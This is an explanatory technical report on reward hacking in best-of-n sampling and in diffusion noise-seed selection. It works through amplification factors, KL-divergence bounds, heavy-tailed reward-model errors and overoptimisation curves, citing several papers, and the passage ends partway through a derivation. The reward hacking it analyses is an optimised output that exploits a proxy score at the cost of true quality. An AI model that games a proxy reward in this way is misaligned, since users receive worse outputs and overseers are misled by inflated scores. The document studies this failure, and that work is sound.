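# Reward hacking when a learned reward model picks samples or noise seeds

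## Background: drawing candidates, scoring them and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling can improve the output of a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, without retraining it. A program draws n candidates for the same request, a second network scores each one, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest score. Engineers train the second network, called the *reward model*, to predict which outputs people would prefer, or which are correct. Papers on image generation often call it a "verifier".

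A learned score is unnecessary when a computer can check the output exactly, as with code that must pass a set of unit tests. Most requests can't be checked this way. No test exists for the tone of a letter or the look of a picture, for example, so the choice depends on the reward model's estimate, which is sometimes wrong. The candidate with the highest score may be very good, or the reward model may have overrated it.

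The *proxy reward* is the score that the reward model gives, and the *true reward* is the quality that the score stands in for. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) writes them as $\hat r(x,y)$ and $r^*(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The true reward can be agreement with human preference, acceptance by a proof checker or a pass on a test suite. Whoever runs the selection sees only $\hat r$. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises but the true reward stays the same or falls. The *base policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the generator before any selection, and it is a probability distribution over possible answers.

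### How a reward model gets its scores

A reward model is usually trained on comparisons between answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Their example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that this was correct as of its last update and that it was worth checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

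Most reward models turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical worth $r$ and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the two answers are equally good, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when $y_1$ is worth 1 more than $y_2$, and to 95% when it is worth 3 more. To build a reward model, engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, the estimated worth $\hat r$. They then adjust the weights to make $-\log\sigma(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l))$ small on average, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject that reward models typically see the comparison data only once, because further passes lead to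 overfitting.

Only the differences between scores affect the predicted preferences, so adding 5 to every score leaves those preferences unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the results of using it.

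The PRISM pair also suggests where errors come from. GPT-4's answer was right, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the annotator's mark applies to the whole answer. One comparison cannot separate these properties, but thousands can if the properties vary separately among them. Liu, Shi and Sun show this precisely for a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of features, $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The training objective then contains only the feature differences between paired answers, so if the two answers in every pair agree on some feature, the data cannot determine its weight. Where correctness and length nearly always go together, the data provide little basis for dividing the credit between them.

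A reward model is consequently most accurate on outputs like those it trained on. Training minimises an average over the comparison data, and common kinds of answer dominate that average. A kind of answer that turns up once in ten thousand pairs contributes very little to it, even if its score is badly off. Theorists build this into their definitions. Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its mean squared error on the base policy's own answers,

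$$\varepsilon^2_{\text{RM}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big],$$

and remark that fitting the reward model to answers from the base policy, which is already standard practice, is a way to make this number small.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also measure closeness on samples from the base policy, but they object to squared error. If people only supply comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. Multiplying all the proxy scores by ten also changes the squared error without changing which candidate scores highest. They instead draw two answers from the base policy and measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which is better, counting a reversed order fully and a tie under only one of them as half.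 The objection seems right for chat and creative writing, where the "true score" of an answer is a convenient fiction, but it is weaker for a sum that is either correct or incorrect. The small example below uses numerical true scores because they are easier to follow, but its conclusion also holds if only the order is real.

### The procedure, with four candidates

For a given prompt, best-of-n has three steps:

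1. Draw n answers from the base policy, each independently of the others.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and n is 4. The scores in the table are invented and use the Bradley–Terry scale. The true scores represent what careful judges would choose. The reward model has learned from pairs like the one about the South African president, and it scores length and caution somewhat too highly.

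| Candidate | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Names Canberra, in one plain sentence | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2. Remarks that Australia has many large cities | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 3. Names Sydney, in three courteous sentences, and advises checking a recent source | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| 4. Names Canberra, misspelt | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Best-of-n returns candidate 3, the answer with Sydney in it. Its proxy reward is 0.6 higher than candidate 1's, which implies that about 65% of judges would prefer it to candidate 1. The true scores imply about 3%. A random pick from the four would have an average proxy reward of about 1.2 and an average true reward of 0.25, whereas candidate 3 has 2.6 and −1.4, so this is reward hacking on a very small scale.

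Candidate 3 is an *exploit*, a kind of output that the reward model scores far above its true quality. The term doesn't imply intent. The base policy produced the answer by ordinary sampling, and nothing in the generator targeted the reward model's weakness. The reward model ranks the other three candidates correctly, so without candidate 3, best-of-n would have returned the best answer.

Drawing, scoring and selecting candidates does not change the generator, so the next user who types the same question gets fresh draws from the same base policy. Some engineers do change the generator by training it on the selected candidates, a method that Lambert calls rejection sampling.

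### Why choosing a noise seed is choosing a picture

A language model chooses each word of its answer with a little randomness, whereas a diffusion model, the common kind of image generator, can take all its randomness at the start. Engineers train a diffusion model on real pictures with random noise added at many strengths, up to a strength that leaves practically nothing of the picture. Given a noisy picture and its noise level, the network learns to estimate which direction of change would make the picture more probable.

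Generation runs the other way. The sampler begins with an array of pure random numbers, the *noise seed*. It computes the network's direction for that array, takes a small step along it, lowers the noise level and repeats until a clean image remains. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, spend 250 evaluations of the network on each picture in one of their set-ups. Written as a differential equation, the path is

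$$dx=-\dot\sigma(t)\,\sigma(t)\,\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma(t))\,dt,$$

where $x$ is the picture in progress, $\sigma(t)$ is the noise level at time $t$, $\dot\sigma(t)$ is its rate of change, and $\nabla_x\log p$ is the direction that the network estimates. Flow models follow a similar plan, with a learned velocity that carries noise to image.

The equation has no random term, so the seed determines the picture, although nobody can tell what the picture will be without running the sampler. Some samplers add fresh noise during sampling, and then the starting array and the later noises together determine the picture. Ma and colleagues describe this as a "fixed mapping" from the noises to the final samples, which exists because the network's computations are deterministic.

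The base policy of an image generator is the distribution of pictures it produces from random seeds. If we draw four seeds, run each to the end, score the four pictures and keep the best seed, we are doing best-of-n with n equal to 4. Ma and colleagues call this random search and say it is essentially best-of-n. They also found a similar failure to the Sydney answer in images, which they call "verifier hacking". Each candidate requires a complete run, so at 250 evaluations per picture, four seeds require 1,000 evaluations, plus the scoring.

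### Bandit problems

A separate body of theory deals with choices based on imperfect estimates. For example, a commuter who has just moved to a new town can drive to work by any of four routes. Traffic varies, so a single trip gives only a little information about a route's average time, and each morning the commuter learns only about the route taken that day. This is a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", in which someone chooses repeatedly among options, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown and can be learned only by trying them. After a week the commuter has an estimate for every route, but the best estimate may be the result of one lucky morning, which is an example of what statisticians call the winner's curse.

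Each of the four candidates is an arm, its proxy reward is the estimate, and best-of-n picks the arm with the highest estimate. Researchers also describe language model training as a bandit problem. Liu, Shi and Sun write that many methods treat it as a *contextual* bandit, in which the prompt is the context, the complete answer is the action, and prompts are independent of one another. Lambert describes the reward as "bandit-style" because a whole response gets one score.

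Unlike best-of-n, the commuter can correct a mistaken estimate, because every drive yields a real travel time. If the favourite route was merely lucky, a few more drives will reveal it. Scoring candidate 3 again gives 2.6 every time, because the error is in the reward model's weights and does not average out. Best-of-n is more like a commuter who must settle on one route for good, using estimates that somebody else collected.

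### Two meanings of "optimising the reward model"

Researchers sometimes speak of a reward model as "being optimised", and the phrase can refer to two quite different procedures.

In the first, engineers train the *generator* to raise its score under a reward model whose weights stay fixed. Liu, Shi and Sun give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

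Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi$ is the generator being trained. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the generator's distribution has moved from the base policy, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is there because a generator that drifts too far may score well by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. In the Australian example, this training could make long, courteous answers about Sydney more common without changing how the reward model scores them.

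In the second, engineers retrain the *reward model* itself on new comparisons. An annotator who saw candidates 1 and 3 side by side would presumably choose Canberra, and a reward model trained on enough such pairs would score the Sydney answer lower. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list as an advantage of human feedback that people can keep refining the reward function as the generator learns. But the new comparisons depend on what the generator now produces and how the pairs are picked. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) examines a common method: sample N answers, have a trusted judge name the best, and pair it with either a random one of the rest or the worst. Best-of-n is therefore both a way to use a reward model and a way to make training data for one.

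Plain best-of-n trains neither the generator nor the reward model, so the candidates come from the same distribution in every round and the same function scores them. This condition is called *stationarity*. Training the generator changes the distribution of candidates, and retraining the reward model changes the scoring function. Many projects alternate between the two.

### From ordinary samples to selected ones

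Suppose one in every hundred answers from the base policy resembles candidate 3. Each of these is worse than every ordinary answer, but the reward model overrates it by 4 points and ranks it above them all. Suppose also that the scores of the other ninety-nine are off by only 0.2, and that the reward model always ranks those answers correctly among themselves. The reward model then looks excellent by two measures. Its mean squared error on the base policy is about 0.2, and it picks the better answer in about 98% of random pairs, since only about two pairs in a hundred contain an overrated answer.

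But whenever a draw includes one of those answers, best-of-n returns one of them, with an error of 4 points. The engineer tested the reward model on ordinary samples, but the user receives a selected one. The rest of this report is about whether we can predict the reward model's errors on the samples it selects from its errors on ordinary samples.

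## How much best-of-n multiplies a rare error

The *amplification factor* of a kind of output is the probability that best-of-n returns it, divided by its probability under the base policy. In the earlier example, one answer in a hundred resembles the courteous answer about Sydney, and the reward model ranks all such answers above the rest. Best-of-4 returns one of them whenever at least one turns up among the four draws, and the chance of that is $1-0.99^4$, or 3.9%. The amplification factor is therefore 3.9. If $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of best-of-n's output and $E$ is a set of possible outputs, then

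$$A_n(E)=\frac{\pi^{(n)}(E)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(E)}.$$

A factor of 1 means that selection leaves this kind of output as common as it was before.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 3.9% depends on four premises.

1. The draws are independent, so knowing one candidate is no help in guessing another.
2. The base policy is fixed, so every candidate comes from the same distribution.
3. The scores are fixed, so an output gets the same proxy reward whenever it appears and whatever it competes with.
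4. The exploit is at the top of the ranking, so it outscores every output that is not an exploit.

The first three premises hold when a program samples an unchanged generator with fresh randomness and scores each output separately. Premises 2 and 3 together amount to stationarity. The fourth depends on which mistakes a given reward model makes, and it can easily be false.

### From scores to percentiles

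Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it selects the same output if we replace each score with its *percentile* $u$, the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* to reduce the procedure to random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose we arrange all possible outputs by score along a line of length 1, giving each a stretch as long as its base probability. Drawing an output from the base policy is then the same as picking a point on the line uniformly at random. This step needs a fixed base policy and fixed scores (premises 2 and 3), because otherwise the stretches would change length or order between draws.

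Best-of-n drops n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. That point lies below $u$ only if all n points do. Since the draws are independent (premise 1), the probabilities multiply, and the chance is $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile,

$$p_n(u)=n\,u^{n-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[u]=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) applies the same density to visual generators. On average, the best of four outputs is at the 80th percentile, and the best of 99 is at the 99th. The density at percentile $u$ is also the factor by which selection multiplies the frequency of outputs there. With n equal to 100, this factor exceeds 1 only above $u=0.955$, so selection makes the top 4.5% of outputs more common and all the others rarer.

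The winner's mean percentile, n/(n+1), is also the chance that it outscores one more draw from the base policy, since n of the n + 1 draws belong to best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot beat a single draw more often than this, as tied scores can only lower the chance. Ties seem to matter little in practice. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) finds that measured mean percentiles are at most about 0.001 below the formula once n reaches 80.

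*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that best-of-n raises the score at every quantile, and calls the result "a safer policy" because the average of its worst scores cannot fall. That is reassuring if the scores are right, but when they come from a learned reward model, the theorem guarantees a higher proxy reward without showing whether the true reward improves.

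### The ceiling

Since $u$ is at most 1, the density $n\,u^{n-1}$ is at most n. Adding it up over any set of outputs gives

$$\pi^{(n)}(E)\le n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(E),$$

so best-of-n cannot make any kind of output more than n times as likely. A shorter argument leads to the same place. Best-of-n can return an exploit only if at least one of the n draws is an exploit. If each draw has probability $p$ of being one, the chance that any of them is cannot exceed $np$. This version needs only the fixed base policy, because it adds probabilities and never multiplies them, so it survives even when candidates depend on one another. It also holds for every reward model, including one that an adversary designed.

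The ceiling partly answers whether errors on ordinary samples predict errors on selected ones. Sriraman and Block use it to show that selection can increase a reward model's rate of wrong comparisons at most n-fold, which is also a step in their bound on best-of-n's losses. The same limit applies to mean squared error. In the Sydney example, that error was about 0.2 on ordinary answers, so it can be at most 0.8 on the answers that best-of-4 returns, and the calculated value is 0.67. At n = 100, the ceiling is 20 and the actual value is about 10. A ceiling of 20 is no longer useful, because no single answer in the example has a squared error above 16.

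### An exploit that outscores everything

Suppose now that an exploit has base probability $p$ and stands at the top of the ranking (premise 4). Best-of-n avoids it only if all n draws miss it, so

$$\pi^{(n)}(E)=1-(1-p)^n.$$

For an exploit with a base probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one of n independent samples contains it is about 1% at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. It passes 50% at n = 693. The amplification factor is 95 at n = 100, close to its ceiling of n, and 632 at n = 1,000, well below it. For this exploit, the factor can never exceed 1,000 because a probability cannot exceed 1.

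When $np$ is small, the amplification factor is almost exactly n. An engineer who reads a hundred ordinary outputs will probably see no example of this exploit, but at n = 100 nearly one user in ten receives one. An exploit that scores only slightly higher than the other outputs is selected just as often as one that scores 4 points higher.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, deliberately built an error of this kind. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, and made the proxy reward equal to the true reward except in the highest few per cent of scores, where the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In one version the faulty region was the top 5%. By the formula above, the winner comes from that region 92% of the time at n = 50, although the reward model is perfect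 on the other 95% of answers. The average true reward eventually fell as n grew. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show how often real reward models fail at the highest scores, because the researchers chose where to put the fault.

### An exploit just below the top

If premise 4 fails, the result can be quite different. Suppose that long, courteous answers naming Sydney outscore 98% of all answers, but that long, courteous answers naming Canberra score higher still. The exploit then fills percentiles 98 to 99. The winner falls in that band if all n draws lie below 0.99 but not all of them lie below 0.98, so the probability is

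$$\pi^{(n)}(E)=0.99^n-0.98^n.$$

The table compares this exploit with two at the top of the ranking, one with a base probability of 0.1% and one with 1%, the same as the exploit in the band.

| n | Top 0.1% | Percentiles 98 to 99 | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 24% | 39% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 23% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.004% | over 99.9% |

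Up to n = 10, best-of-n returns the two exploits with a base probability of 1% at similar rates. It amplifies the one in the band 24-fold at n = 50, and that exploit's probability peaks at about 25% near n = 69 before declining. From n = 458 onwards, best-of-n returns it less often than the base policy does. With 500 draws, for example, there is about a 99% chance that at least one output comes from the top 1%, and any such output scores higher than the exploit. If the top outputs are good, a large enough n therefore undoes the harm from a smaller n.

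A large n can still be unsafe, because a reward model can have more than one flaw. Suppose it has a second exploit that gets the highest scores and has a base probability of one in 100,000. The total chance of returning an exploit is then about 25% at n = 69, 0.8% at n = 700 and 63% at n = 100,000, so someone who tested the system at n = 700 would see few exploits.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

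Researchers often describe the strength of selection by the KL divergence between best-of-n's output and the base policy. It is the average, over the outputs that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of the amplification factor:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ has mean $-1/n$ under the winner's density. The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The result grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while the ceiling on amplification grows in proportion to n.

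Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which papers had quoted for years as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring one with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so its probability can at most double. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

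The difference arises because the same output can be drawn more than once, which adds a candidate but no new choice. If no single output has a probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For a long answer, $\delta$ may be one in a billion or less, so the overstatement at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is less accurate for short factual questions. When they asked Gemma 9B, a Google language model, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about n = 20. For outputs that vary continuously, with no tied scores, the integral above is exact. Beirami and colleagues credit *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* with extending the upper bound to such cases, including diffusion models.

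Tied scores have the same effect as repeated outputs. A block of tied outputs that stretches from percentile $a$ to percentile $b$ wins with probability $b^n-a^n$, and dividing by its base probability gives an amplification factor of

$$\frac{b^n-a^n}{b-a}.$$

Suppose a reward model gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and a tenth of all outputs get a 10. Best-of-n can then make those outputs at most ten times as common, however many candidates we draw. If the exploit with base probability 0.001 gets a 10 and the program breaks ties at random, best-of-100 returns it about 1% of the time. If the reward model instead scored the exploit above every other output, best-of-100 would return it 9.5% of the time. Coarse scores also prevent best-of-n from distinguishing a good output from an excellent one.

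### Why KL divergence does not measure exploitation

The divergence from the base policy, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, does not depend on the quality of the reward model. If a program scored each answer with an arbitrary number computed from its text, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers would be useless, but it would move the output exactly as far from the base policy, 3.6 nats, as choosing with a perfect reward model. Similarly, the divergence at n = 500 is 5.2 nats in every column of the table, although two exploits with the same base probability have a 0.7% and a 99% chance of being the output.

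KL divergence is an average, so it can also hide a large change in the probability of a rare output. Beirami and colleagues plot a generator with five possible outputs, in which the highest-scoring one has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence levels off early and rises again only when n approaches 10,000, where the rare output begins to appear regularly. If that output is an exploit, its amplification factor is already 99.5 at n = 100. But best-of-n still returns it only 1% of the time, so it contributes less than 0.05 nats to a total divergence of roughly 1.4.

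Two selection rules with equal KL divergence can select the same exploit at different rates. Beirami and colleagues also study "rewind-and-repeat", which draws outputs one at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction $w$ of the base policy's outputs reach the threshold, the divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and each of those outputs becomes $1/w$ times as likely. To match the divergence of best-of-100, the top 2.7% of outputs must reach the threshold, and each becomes 37 times as likely. The exploit in the top 0.1% then has a 3.7% chance of being selected, compared with 9.5% under best-of-100, but the exploit in percentiles 98 to 99 has a 37% chance, compared with 23%.

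When a method trains the generator, even a small KL divergence can allow an enormous amplification. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a billion, and a trained generator produces it 5% of the time but is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is only 0.84 nats, about the same as for best-of-5. Best-of-5 could make the exploit at most five times as likely, but this generator makes it 50 million times as likely. Training with a KL penalty doesn't exclude such cases. Huang and colleagues point out that the ideal result of that training reweights each output by a factor proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, and that this factor can be exponentially large.

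A forecast of true reward therefore needs information about the reward model as well as the divergence. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive such a forecast for gentle optimisation. They reweight a fixed set of outputs in proportion to $\exp(t\hat r)$, with $t$ starting at zero. At a divergence of $d$ nats, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately $A\sqrt{d}+Bd$. $A$ measures how closely the proxy reward follows the human ratings. $B$ depends largely on the quality of the outputs with extreme scores, so two reward models with the same correlation can have different gains. When they trained a language model on preference pairs, it achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would give at the same divergence. They test their forecasts only up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 is at 0.19, so the result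 is a poor guide to the large values of n at which rare exploits appear.

Finding where known exploits rank is more informative. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that samples from the base policy are enough to estimate how much more likely best-of-n makes a given output. An engineer can score a large batch of ordinary outputs, look up the percentile of each exploit reviewers have found, and compute its amplification factor for any n without running best-of-n. The estimate is generally biased for a finite batch, and the method cannot help with exploits nobody has seen. A batch of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no examples of an exploit with a base probability of one in 10,000.

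## When drawing more samples makes the result worse

Drawing more samples makes some exploits more common, but it also gives the program more good candidates to choose from. Average true reward falls only when the harm from the exploits outweighs the gain on everything else. This may never happen, however many samples are drawn, even if the reward model misjudges every output.

### A noisy reward model that never causes a decline

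Suppose the proxy reward of an output is its quality $V$ plus an error $X$, so $U=V+X$. Across the base policy's outputs, $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is a poor reward model, because half the variance in its scores is noise and it scores the better of two random outputs higher only 75% of the time.

The largest of 100 standard normal numbers is 2.51 on average. The scores here have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the winner of best-of-100 has a mean score of 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to that score, so each averages 1.77. The reward model therefore overrates the winner by 1.77 on average, an effect called the winner's curse. But a quality of 1.77 still exceeds that of 96% of ordinary outputs, and the winner's average quality rises to 2.29 with 1,000 draws.

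If the error has standard deviation $s$, and $m_n$ is the mean of the largest of n standard normal numbers, the winner's average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}]=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

Since $m_n$ grows without limit, a larger error slows the rise in true reward but never reverses it, so the winner's curse alone is not reward hacking.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much more probability at the extremes. An error above 8 is then only about seven times rarer than an error above 4, compared with about 50 billion times rarer when the error is standard normal.

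The table gives the winner's average quality for this error and for two normal ones. Quality is standard normal in every column.

| n | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Normal error, standard deviation 1.73 | Student's t error, standard deviation 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.93 | 0.16 |

With the Student's t error, quality peaks at just under 0.9 near n = 20 and then falls back towards 0, the base policy's average. The last two columns have the same mean squared error on ordinary outputs and the same correlation between score and quality, so an engineer could not tell from those two figures alone which column applied.

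An output can reach a score of 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with average quality and an error of 10. If quality and error are both standard normal, the even split is far more likely. With the Student's t error, average quality with an error of 10 is roughly 20,000 times as likely as the even split. A very high score is then evidence of a large error and only weak evidence of high quality.

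*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives general conditions for both outcomes. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail $\bar F(x)=\Pr(X>x)$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that $e^{ax}\bar F(x)\to\infty$ for all $a>0$, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Two of the paper's theorems concern a random output among those that score at least $t$, as $t$ grows. Both require the error to be independent of quality, and quality to have a finite mean.

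- Average quality returns to that of the base policy if the error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter: $t^p\bar F_V(t)/\bar F_X(t)\to0$ for some $p>1$.
- Average quality grows without limit if $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)\to0$ and quality has no upper bound.

The Student's t error meets the conditions for the return to average, and normal errors meet those for unlimited growth. An exponential error meets neither set of conditions, because its tail probability shrinks by the same factor with each unit increase in the error.

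These theorems are about a score threshold, but they also apply to best-of-n. If we know the second-highest score among the n candidates, the winner is a random base-policy output whose score exceeds it. The second-highest score thus acts as the threshold, and it rises as n grows.

Their main result is about training a generator with a KL penalty, where heavy tails do even more damage. For any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some generator has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a generator produces outputs with Student's t errors above one million once in 100,000 answers. This raises the average score by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Best-of-n could not do this at any practical n, because it can make an output at most n times as likely and this generator makes those outputs about nine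 trillion times as likely.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A gradient-based search for high-scoring token strings also found nothing extreme. A generator that used the best string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

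This is moderately reassuring, but the measurements are of the tail of the *score*, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Also, 16,000 samples give little information about anything rarer than one in 16,000.

### The gold-model experiments

The best-known measurements of the decline come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are too expensive to collect for every output at every n, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then used each proxy to select outputs or to train a language model, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation against the proxy increased, the gold score typically rose at first and then fell.

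They fitted a curve for each method, with $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the base policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

RL is reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to raise its proxy reward. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d=2.5$, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so a divergence below the peak for one method may be past the peak for the other.

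Both formulas eventually decrease whenever $\beta$ is positive, so a good fit to data from before the peak is weak evidence that a peak exists. In the first column of the table above, the winner's quality is between 0.92 and 0.95 times $d$ in every row, so independent normal errors would give a $\beta$ close to zero. The forecast by Choi, Nam and Lee has the same two terms as the best-of-n formula, but its second coefficient can have either sign.

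The peaks are hard to reconcile with the light-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues measured, because such errors should never produce a decline if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors do depend on quality, so the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be poor. They say it is also possible that a better search would find heavy tails, or that Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models had them.

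Later experiments have reproduced the decline without settling its cause. Huang and colleagues observed it on school mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct, so the decline is not an artefact of using one learned model to judge another.

### What decides where the peak is

Both the tail of the error and its dependence on quality affect the result through a single curve. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of the base policy's outputs at proxy percentile $u$. Best-of-n gives percentile $u$ the density $n\,u^{n-1}$, so its average true reward is

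$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As n grows, the winner's percentile approaches 1 and $f(n)$ approaches the true reward of the highest-scoring outputs. Once n is large enough, drawing more samples keeps improving the result if $r$ is still rising at the highest percentiles, but makes it worse if $r$ falls there, even if the reward model works well everywhere else.

Khalaf and colleagues define the *hacking threshold* as the strength of selection beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence still rise. Their central theorem has the name "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It states that $f$ either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, which leaves four possibilities:

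| Regime | Slope of $r$ at the lowest scores | Slope of $r$ at the highest scores | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | up or flat | up or flat | rises |
| Reward hacking | up | down | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | down | up | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | down or flat | down or flat | falls |

"Inevitability" is too strong a word, since steady improvement is one of the four cases. A decline is inevitable only if true reward falls at the highest scores. The test at the lowest scores can also mislead, because it describes how the formula behaves as $n$ approaches zero, whereas real selection starts at $n = 1$. If $r$ peaks at a low percentile, drawing a second sample may already make the result worse.

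The theorem is also too broad as stated, since it covers any bounded true reward. In the earlier example of a generator with two exploits, suppose all other outputs are equally good. As n grows, best-of-n's chance of returning an exploit rises, drops almost to zero and rises again. True reward therefore falls, recovers and falls again, so it has two turning points. The proof fails here because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion still holds if $r$ itself has at most one turning point. An engineer who sees true reward decline and then recover can't assume that the recovery will last.

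### Finding the threshold

At the hacking threshold, the derivative of $f$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive above percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below it, so a slight increase in n moves probability from outputs below that point to outputs above it. The point is percentile 90.5 at n = 10 and percentile 99 at n = 100. At the threshold n, the gain in true reward above the point offsets the loss below it.

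For a concrete case, suppose true reward equals the percentile, $r(u)=u$, except in the top fraction $p$ of scores, where it is 0. The integral then gives

$$f(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}(1-p)^{n+1}.$$

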